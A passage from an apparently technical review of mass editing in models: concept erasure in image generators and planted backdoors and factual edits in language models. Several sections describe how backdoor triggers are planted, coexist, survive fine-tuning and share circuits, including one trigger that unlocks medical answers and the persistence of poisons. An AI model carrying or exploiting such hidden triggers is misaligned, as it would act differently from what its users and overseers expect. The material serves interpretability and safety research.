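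A second test of UCE suggests that protecting other artists during erasure matters a great deal. When Lu and colleagues used UCE to erase 100 artists, the model was badly damaged and FID rose to 77.7. In the original paper, erasing the same number left the model nearly intact, with an FID of 15.1. Both groups compared generated pictures with real photographs, and their unedited models scored almost the same. The two groups erased different artists, but Lu's group also had a list of only 100 artists to retain, whereas Gandikota's group preserved 900.

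Celebrities are harder for UCE than artists. In *SPEED*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) erased 10, 50 and 100 celebrities and measured how often the model still drew 100 others recognizably. The original model did so 90% of the time. After UCE, the rates were 71%, 32% and 21%, respectively. MACE did much better, at 88%, 84% and 80%, although Lu and colleagues, who developed it, warn that its decline between 10 and 100 erased concepts could become a limitation with thousands. MACE is also slow, because it trains an adapter for every concept (*Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, 2026). SPEED, which needs no training, reached 89%, 88% and 86%, and erased 100 celebrities in five seconds.

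SPEED is one of the methods that confine an edit to directions the preserved text vectors don't use. With 768 dimensions, preserving 100 independent vectors leaves 668 such directions, and preserving 768 leaves none. Some of the preserved lists in Li and colleagues' other tests had more than 1,300 entries, so the method drops from the list concepts that the edit would barely affect. When they erased Van Gogh, dropping those concepts reduced the harm to four other artists' styles, lowering the average FID against the original model's pictures from 48.2 to 38.0.

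Li and colleagues also present a proof that UCE's error on preserved concepts can never be zero. The proof fails when the edited text vectors are all perpendicular to the preserved ones, because UCE's formula then leaves the preserved concepts exactly as they were. The harm therefore depends on the overlap between text vectors and is not an inevitable result of solving by least squares. It can appear within the first few edits. The FID for Pikachu, which nobody had edited, rose from 19.1 to 23.5 to 29.2 as UCE erased Snoopy, then Mickey, then SpongeBob.

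### Edits in the text encoder

*Editing Massive Concepts in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Xiong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces EMCID, a method that edits the text encoder's feed-forward layers and leaves the denoising network's weights unchanged. EMCID first finds the output that would make each edited word produce its new concept, then solves for all the edits together. Spreading the edits over more layers made them stronger but did more harm to other concepts.

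The group rewrote up to 300 kinds of object and erased up to 1,000 artists' styles. It reports that 300 object edits had only a minor effect on unedited objects, and that erasing 1,000 styles caused almost no loss of general quality. Each object was replaced with one of the five nearest available concepts, such as a timber wolf with a tiger. These edits may need smaller changes than edits between unrelated concepts, such as a dog and a chandelier.

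A third test corrected 140 names that Stable Diffusion misunderstood, such as "snowbird", a less common name for the junco. On varied prompts, a classifier's average confidence in the right answer rose by 0.35. Its confidence for pictures of unedited classes fell by 0.14, so the edits clearly harmed other classes. Editing with UCE made the model collapse, and confidence for unedited classes fell by 0.75.

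EMCID currently has the highest edit counts for image generators, but it edits the text encoder, which poisons normally can't change. Its counts therefore don't establish that the denoising network could hold 1,000 poisons.

### All at once or one at a time

A method that solves for all edits together can account for their overlaps. But a model owner who receives requests over several months has to edit a model that already contains earlier changes, and the latest calculation may not protect those changes.

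*Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) used training-based methods to compare erasing concepts one after another with erasing them together. The methods worked well for the first concept, but as more were erased one by one, the damage built up much more than when the same concepts were erased together. However, erasing them together means starting again from the original model with every new request, which takes longer each time.

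In *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the faster, closed-form methods by erasing 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion 1.4 one at a time. SPEED's FID on COCO captions reached 107.2, compared with 45.0 when Li and colleagues erased 100 celebrities at once. Both groups measured FID against the original model's images for 1,000 captions. With SPEED, celebrities who were not erased kept 95% of their original recognition rate after simultaneous editing and 77% after sequential editing. These figures are relative to the unedited model because the two groups used different recognition software. UCE did badly both ways, with an FID of 185.5 after simultaneous editing and 241.4 after sequential editing.

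Images generated for the erased names also degraded. The edits were supposed to turn each celebrity into a generic person, but some prompts eventually produced noise.

To explain the damage, Wu and colleagues write the i-th edit as αᵢβᵢᵀ. The vector βᵢ determines how strongly a prompt triggers the edit, and αᵢ is the change the edit makes to the output. The squared size of the total change for a text vector c is then

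Σᵢ Σⱼ (βᵢ·c)(αᵢ·αⱼ)(βⱼ·c)

With 100 edits, 100 of these terms pair an edit with itself and 9,900 pair two different edits, so the damage can be much greater if the edits push the output in similar directions.

Erasure makes this worse by mapping every celebrity to the same word, "person". Each edit slightly changes how the model handles that word, and all these changes affect any prompt that resembles it. The group's method, CEASE, adds two safeguards to SPEED. One keeps the output for "person" fixed. The other checks for interference and, if it detects any, makes each new output change perpendicular to the main directions of earlier changes.

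| Safeguards | FID on COCO | Other celebrities recognized |
|---|---|---|
| Neither (SPEED) | 107.2 | 54.4% |
| Perpendicular output changes only | 59.7 | 63.7% |
| "Person" kept fixed only | 48.6 | 65.2% |
| Both (CEASE) | 46.2 | 65.9% |

The unedited model's recognition rate was 70.6%. Forcing the output changes to be perpendicular helped a great deal on its own, so the edits interfered with each other without that constraint. The constraint added little once "person" was held fixed. Protecting that one shared word helped more than separating the edits from each other.

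With both safeguards, 100 successive edits did about as little harm, measured by FID, as SPEED's 100 simultaneous edits. Most of the damage in the unprotected sequence therefore came from how the edits were made, not from a lack of room in the matrices. CEASE's results for 100 styles and 100 objects were slightly worse, with FIDs of 50.3 and 62.1. The tests covered only Stable Diffusion models and stopped at 100 edits.

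The formula doesn't explain everything. UCE changed the value matrices' outputs for COCO prompts slightly less than CEASE did, yet its pictures were much worse. UCE also edits the key matrices, which this measurement leaves out, and changing them can redirect attention across the whole picture.

### Damage that overall scores miss

Most of these comparisons rely on FID and CLIP scores for COCO captions, which describe everyday scenes. A model can still score well after losing the ability to generate almost every celebrity, because the captions rarely require a particular person's likeness.

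Damage to concepts that were meant to survive may barely show in FID and CLIP scores. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, Sculpting Memory had an FID of 47.5 after 100 successive erasures, close to CEASE's 46.2, and its CLIP score was only about one point lower. But the celebrities meant to survive were recognizable in 0.3% of its pictures, compared with 65.9% for CEASE. Correcting 140 names with EMCID caused similar but milder damage. FID rose only from 13.9 to 15.0 and the CLIP score fell from 26.6 to 26.2, while the classifier's confidence in unedited classes fell by 0.14.

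A score for how well a picture matches its prompt can rise even as a concept disappears. When *Orthogonal Adaptation* merged three ordinary adapters, the merged model followed the rest of the prompt better but drew the wrong person, so the score rose from 0.613 to 0.682 while face recognition fell from 68.3% to 9.8%.

*The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) finds the same weakness in a related field, training models to refuse unsafe content. The adjusted models looked competitive on FID and CLIP score but consistently did worse than the original on TIFA, which uses questions about each picture to check its objects, attributes, counts and relationships. Mass editing studies rarely include such a test, so some of them probably overstate how many edits a model can tolerate on every measure except general picture quality.

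### Edit counts by method

The results below come from three groups of tests. In group A, the researchers made all the edits at once, and FID measures the distance from the original model's pictures. In group B, they made the edits one at a time and measured FID the same way. FIDs in A and B are roughly comparable with each other but not with those in group C, where FID measures the distance from real photographs and an unedited model scores about 14. Recognition rates are comparable only within a group.

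| Group | Method | Edits | Erased concepts recognized | Unedited concepts recognized | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | UCE | 100 celebrities | 0% | 21% (originally 90%) | 185.5 |
| A | MACE | 100 celebrities | 5% | 80% (originally 90%) | 50.4 |
| A | SPEED | 100 celebrities | 6% | 86% (originally 90%) | 45.0 |
| B | UCE | 100 celebrities | 0% | 0% (originally 71%) | 241.4 |
| B | SPEED | 100 celebrities | 0.3% | 54% (originally 71%) | 107.2 |
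| B | CEASE | 100 celebrities | 3.5% | 66% (originally 71%) | 46.2 |
| C | UCE, 900 artists preserved | 100 styles | – | – | 15.1 |
| C | UCE, tested by Lu and colleagues | 100 styles | – | – | 77.7 |
| C | UCE, 500 artists preserved | 500 styles | – | – | 72.4 |
| C | MACE | 100 styles | – | – | 12.7 |
| C | UCE | 140 corrected names | – | – | 138.4 |
| C | EMCID (text encoder) | 140 corrected names | – | – | 15.0 |

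UCE appears in all three groups, and its results for about 100 edits range from almost no damage to collapse. The number of edits Stable Diffusion can hold therefore depends on the method, the kind of concept, how many concepts share a destination, and how much of the model's other knowledge the editor protects.

### Why a successful edit doesn't imply separate storage

A joint solution can set the outputs for up to 768 independent text vectors in a matrix with 768 columns, whatever the matrix contained before. Even if the matrix held random numbers, which store no concepts, the same calculation could edit 100 outputs and preserve another 100. A hundred successful edits therefore show that the matrix can produce the requested outputs, but not whether the model stored the original concepts in separate weights.

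*Empty SPACE* (2026) erases concepts with a calculation that returns a sparse matrix, in which many of the weights are zero. This sparsity also doesn't show whether concepts occupy separate parameters, because every concept still passes through the same nonzero weights.

The side effects are more informative. If concepts had separate weights and edits changed only those weights, ordinary adapters could be added without losing people, and a sequence of erasures wouldn't need to protect the word "person". Editing methods have to prevent such interference through the preservation term, extra constraints or a joint solution. In poisoning, the clean training pictures have a similar effect, but they cover only what is in the dataset, and nobody checks that they protect the concepts most at risk.

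## Language models: coexisting backdoors and accumulating edits

People also plant backdoors in language models and edit single facts in them, and one such change usually seems not to affect the others. The evidence about why is in some ways better than for image generators. Researchers have removed backdoors one at a time to see which others disappear, and have traced the parts of a network involved in responding to a trigger. They have also made tens of thousands of edits to one model, while tests on image generators stop at about a thousand. Success is easier to score too, because a program can check whether a reply is in French, while CLIP can keep putting an image in the same category after its quality has dropped considerably.

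Findings from language models carry over only partly to image generators. A backdoor adds a response to an unusual phrase, while a Nightshade poison has to overwrite what the model draws for an ordinary word. Editing one fact in a language model is also a smaller change than altering every picture of a dog. An image generator's text encoder normally stays fixed during training, but training a language model can change every layer, including those that distinguish a trigger from other text. Editing methods for language models mostly change feed-forward matrices, which have much longer keys (14,336 entries in Llama 3 8B) than the cross-attention matrices of Stable Diffusion 1.5 (768 entries).

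### Four behaviours in one model

In *Backdoor4Good*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors meant to be useful. One made the model refuse harmful requests, one made it state a fixed identity, one gave its replies a friendly opening, and one unlocked medical answers. The triggers were markers in the system prompt, the instructions a model's operator supplies before the user's message.

The group first planted each behaviour in a separate copy of the model. The table shows how often prompts with the trigger produced the behaviour. The last column gives the highest rate for any of the four on prompts without the trigger.

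| Model | Refusal | Identity | Style | Medical access | Highest rate without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | 100% | 94% | 82% | 2% |

The group then planted all four behaviours in one model. In Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, the rates stayed nearly perfect. In Gemma 2, three still worked reliably, but medical access worked much less often than before.

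Li and colleagues conclude that the behaviours share resources inside the model and may compete for them. This is plausible, but they tested only the outputs. Medical access was already Gemma's weakest behaviour on its own, so a small disturbance might have broken it. It also conflicts with the refusal behaviour, because medical access teaches the model to answer more freely and refusal teaches it to decline. The near-perfect rates in the other two models don't rule out interference, because a planted reply can become somewhat less likely and still be the one the model gives.

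The planted behaviours mostly survived further fine-tuning on general instructions, but fine-tuning on code weakened some of them. An edit can therefore survive later training on unrelated data, though data sparsity alone does not imply either outcome.

### Ten triggers in an image classifier

An earlier study with the same first author, *Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024), tested more triggers, though in image classifiers. It used ten visual patterns, such as a small checkerboard or a slight warping of the picture. An attack succeeded if the classifier assigned a picture with the pattern to the attacker's target class.

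When the group put all ten triggers into one CIFAR-10 training set, each in 1% of the pictures, they coexisted well. Average success across four network designs was 98.5% when every trigger had the same target class and 86.4% when the targets were random. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed above 95% in both cases.

Two triggers account for most of the difference. With random targets, the checkerboard succeeded 52% of the time and a slightly altered version of it 42%, while the other eight triggers each succeeded at least 88% of the time. With a shared target, both checkerboards succeeded more than 99% of the time. An associative memory should behave this way. Triggers that look alike have similar keys, so it is hard for the network to return different values for them, but the overlap does no harm when the values are the same.

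Adding the triggers one after another worked much less well. The first trigger, a single altered pixel, succeeded 92% of the time on its own, 41% after the group added a second trigger, and 2% after a third. The experiment probably left the earlier triggers' examples out of the later training data. The paper's formulas include them, but then the last stage would have used nearly the same mixture as the joint runs, in which all ten triggers worked. If the examples were left out, the result shows how quickly an edit can disappear when later training both omits its examples and adds a competing edit.

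Some triggers also activated each other's backdoors. The checkerboard trigger's success rate had fallen to 45%, but it returned to 100% after Li and colleagues added a trigger with a similar pattern. They attribute this to similar pixels in the patterns.

### Removing one backdoor at a time

Backdoors that work side by side may still depend on the same parts of the network. Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, tested this by removing backdoors one at a time and checking the rest. They worked with eight:

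- two switched the output to French or German
- two made its tone positive or negative
- two produced a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or the same with Alice
- two put the text in capitals or in lower case.

The six models were two sizes each of Qwen3, Llama 3 and Gaperon. Gaperon is a family of French and English models whose developers had planted harmless French and German triggers during the original training. The group added only the other six backdoors to the Gaperon models.

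To remove a backdoor, the group trained the model for 20 steps on ordinary English text. In 1% of the passages, normal text followed the trigger, so the model learned to ignore it. A control run used text without triggers. The group then appended each trigger to 1,000 English passages and counted how often the planted behaviour appeared.

In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German, capitals or lower-case backdoor also suppressed the French one. Removing the Bob sentence left the French backdoor almost intact. The control run changed nothing, so the model hadn't just forgotten its backdoors while training on clean text. General damage can't explain the result either, because the models' scores on three standard benchmarks stayed within about two points of the control's.

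The influence was usually mutual, except with the fixed sentences. Removing a fixed sentence weakened some other kinds of backdoor, but the fixed sentences still appeared nearly every time after the group removed other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that the fixed sentences rely on a broader or more robust mechanism.

In Gaperon 8B, removing either of the original language backdoors also removed the other and weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the group had added much later. Removing the lower-case backdoor weakened both language backdoors. Even edits made at different stages of training can therefore share mechanisms.

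To explain which removals spread, the group compared what they changed inside the model. Take prompts that contain the French trigger. For each component of the network (an attention head or a feed-forward layer), one measures the cosine distance between its output before and after a removal, and averages this over the prompts. The result is a profile with one number per component. The distance between the profiles of removals i and j is

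Σ_ℓ |d_i(ℓ) − d_j(ℓ)|

where d_i(ℓ) is the average change that removal i makes in component ℓ. If the German removal changes the processing of the French trigger in the same places and by the same amounts as the French removal does, the distance is small.

Backdoors tended to be weaker when the distance was smaller. In the Qwen and Llama models, the rank correlation between the distance and the backdoor's remaining success rate was between 0.88 and 0.95, where 1 means the two always rise and fall together. In the Gaperon models it was about 0.7. A backdoor usually kept working until the distance fell to a certain level, then failed abruptly.

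Some of this correlation would arise regardless of how the removals work. Once any removal stops a trigger from producing French, the later layers process an English continuation, so their outputs will resemble those after the French removal. The measure also ignores direction, so two removals that changed the same heads in perpendicular directions would count as close.

The finding that removing one backdoor weakens others doesn't depend on this measure, but it has another weakness. All eight triggers consisted of three unusual words, and Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that the model may partly have learned to ignore that format. This can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoors that produced fixed sentences had the same kind of trigger and survived. As a further check, the group replaced the trigger for a positive tone with ten owl emojis. Removing that backdoor still noticeably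 weakened the French one, though removing the French one had little effect on the positive-tone backdoor.

Transfer increased with the learning rate and with the share of passages that contained the trigger, much as Nightshade's damage spread further at higher doses. If each backdoor had its own weights, and removing it changed only those, then removing one would not disable the others at any dose. The eight backdoors still coexisted, so coexistence is poor evidence that backdoors occupy separate weights.

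### The same heads, different directions

Researchers have also used the Gaperon triggers to look directly for shared mechanisms. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, focusing on attention heads, which work in parallel within an attention layer and each have their own weights.

The group gave the model English text followed by a fake trigger. They then replaced one head's output with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much more likely a French continuation became. They repeated this for every head and identified the ten that increased that likelihood most. They also compared French and English contexts in a similar way, with no trigger, to identify the ten heads that mattered most for continuing in French normally. They did the same for German.

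Three to six of each trigger's ten heads were also among the top ten for its language. Two random sets of ten would seldom share any. The French and German triggers also shared three heads in the smallest model, five in the middle one and six in the largest.

Sharing therefore grew with size, although Hu and colleagues concluded that larger language models store facts with less superposition. The two findings are compatible because behaviours can share a head without sharing a direction. In each model, Lasnier's group examined the head that overlapped most. Its average outputs for French and German were much closer to perpendicular than its outputs for a trigger and ordinary text in the same language, which had a cosine similarity of 0.37 to 0.80, apart from one value of 0.13 for French in the smallest model. This is close to the weak form of parameter separation, in which two behaviours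 use the same weights in different directions.

But the shared heads are only part of the mechanism. Switching them off made both triggered and ordinary German harder for the models to predict, but hardly affected French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that those models had learned other ways to predict French because they were trained on so much of it.

How separate a backdoor looks can also depend on the layer. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of Gaperon 8B. Many early attention heads combine the trigger's words, each contributing no more than about 3% of the effect. In the middle layers, simple classifiers trained to recognize French identify the text as English. But disrupting the trigger's signal in any of these layers stops the switch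 to French, so the signal must be there. The last feed-forward layer, which also processes ordinary French, turns the signal into French words and accounts for about 62% of the effect.

The group describes the middle part of this route as perpendicular to ordinary French. That is uncertain, because it also found no stable direction for ordinary French in many of those layers. But a backdoor can apparently be hard to relate to normal processing for half the network and still depend on the same weights as normal processing at the end.

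*LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) used sparse autoencoders to look for features that were active on a trigger but not on translation requests or ordinary text. In Gaperon 1B, the French and German triggers shared no such features in any of the ten layers that allowed a comparison. In Gaperon 8B, they shared some in 13 of 27 layers. However, Lasnier's group found that the two triggers share three of their ten main heads even in the 1B model. Two behaviours can therefore use the same weights even when sparse autoencoders reveal no shared features.

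Shared features can also mislead in the other direction, because a feature that detects a trigger need not control its effect. At layer 15 of the 8B model, Antoun and colleagues found features in the attention and feed-forward outputs that identified the triggers perfectly, but manipulating them barely changed the output language. Manipulating features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, had a much larger effect. Switching off one selected set reduced the rate of French output after the trigger from 82% to 3%, and switching off another reduced German from 92% to zero. Two triggers could easily share a feature that responds to odd phrases but use different features to change the language.

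### Thousands of factual edits

Rewriting facts allows much larger tests, because researchers can draw thousands of edits from a standard dataset and check each one automatically. As with image generators, making the edits together works far better than making them in sequence. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which wrote 10,000 facts into GPT-J in a single calculation, and 96.7% of the edits worked. When ROME made the same edits one by one, 21.0% worked. Even plain fine-tuning on all the facts had a success rate of 69.6%, probably because it was a single optimization. On unrelated questions, the model edited with ROME was right only 0.9% of the time, compared with 26.6% for the one edited with MEMIT.

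Later research has focused on successive edits. The first three rows of the table come from *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), the fourth from Suresh and Hariharan's *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), the fifth from Liu and colleagues, and the last from *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*.

| Editor | Model | Result of successive editing |
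|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-J and GPT2-XL | Sudden forgetting after 100 to 1,000 edits |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | Sudden forgetting before 1,500 edits |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | Sudden forgetting around 4,000 edits |
| AlphaEdit | Models in the reproduction study | Stable to 3,000 edits, declining after about 5,000 |
| BetaEdit | Llama 3, GPT-J and Qwen3 | Still effective after 10,000 edits |
| Protecting each matrix's strongest directions | Llama 3 | Still effective after 20,000 edits |

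Limited capacity can't easily explain the early failures. GPT-J has four times as many parameters as GPT2-XL, and the keys of its edited matrices have 16,384 entries rather than 6,400, yet MEMIT damaged it after fewer edits. Some of ROME's collapses came from the flaw in its original implementation rather than from the number of edits.

*AlphaEdit* (2024) introduced an editor that, like SPEED for image generators, confines its changes to directions that existing keys don't use. Let the columns of K₀ be the keys of facts to preserve. The method calculates a matrix P for which PK₀ = 0, and replaces each planned change Δ with ΔP. The preserved facts then keep their values exactly, whatever Δ is, because

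(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀

The guarantee is only approximate, because no direction is completely free in practice. Liu and colleagues measured the resulting error in Llama 3 over 2,000 edits. The error grew as edits accumulated and was often larger than with MEMIT, which offers no such guarantee.

Suresh and Hariharan confirmed that AlphaEdit works at the scale its developers tested. They made 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B in 20 successive batches of 100. Afterwards, the model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 99% of the edits. But the share of closely related facts it still got right fell from 89% to 69%, and in GPT-J it fell from 83% to 76%. This is the language-model counterpart of bleed-through, and it appears well before the edits start to fail.

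Large-scale editing also weakened some of the models' general abilities. Suresh and Hariharan found that edited models scored lower on tests of reading comprehension and common sense and became worse at refusing unsafe requests. *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse* likewise reports that general abilities eventually collapse under AlphaEdit, although it withstands more edits than older editors. The paper explains that AlphaEdit protects a sample of facts, while successive edits mainly disturb directions that general abilities depend on.

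BetaEdit, the method of Liu and colleagues, restores an explicit penalty for disturbing existing knowledge. It also periodically recalculates the free directions to exclude the keys of earlier edits. On Qwen3 4B, several other editors succeeded on 44% to 88% of edits after 300 edits, but on none after 5,000. Liu and colleagues counted an edit as successful only if the new answer was the most likely of all possible answers. This test is stricter than Suresh and Hariharan's, so the limits in the table aren't directly comparable.

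Other recent editors extend the same idea. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), EvoEdit updates the free directions as edits accumulate, and LOKI is designed to work without a stored record of earlier edits.

None of these methods gives each fact its own weights. Liu's group put all its edits to Llama 3 into the same five layers, and each edit generally changes every weight in the matrices it touches. By the √(N/d) rule from the associative-memory illustration, simply adding 10,000 unrelated edits to a matrix with random keys of 14,336 entries would disturb the output for any other key by about 0.84 times the size of one edit, enough to obscure much of what the matrix stored. The edits survive because the methods calculate each one to account for the keys already in use.
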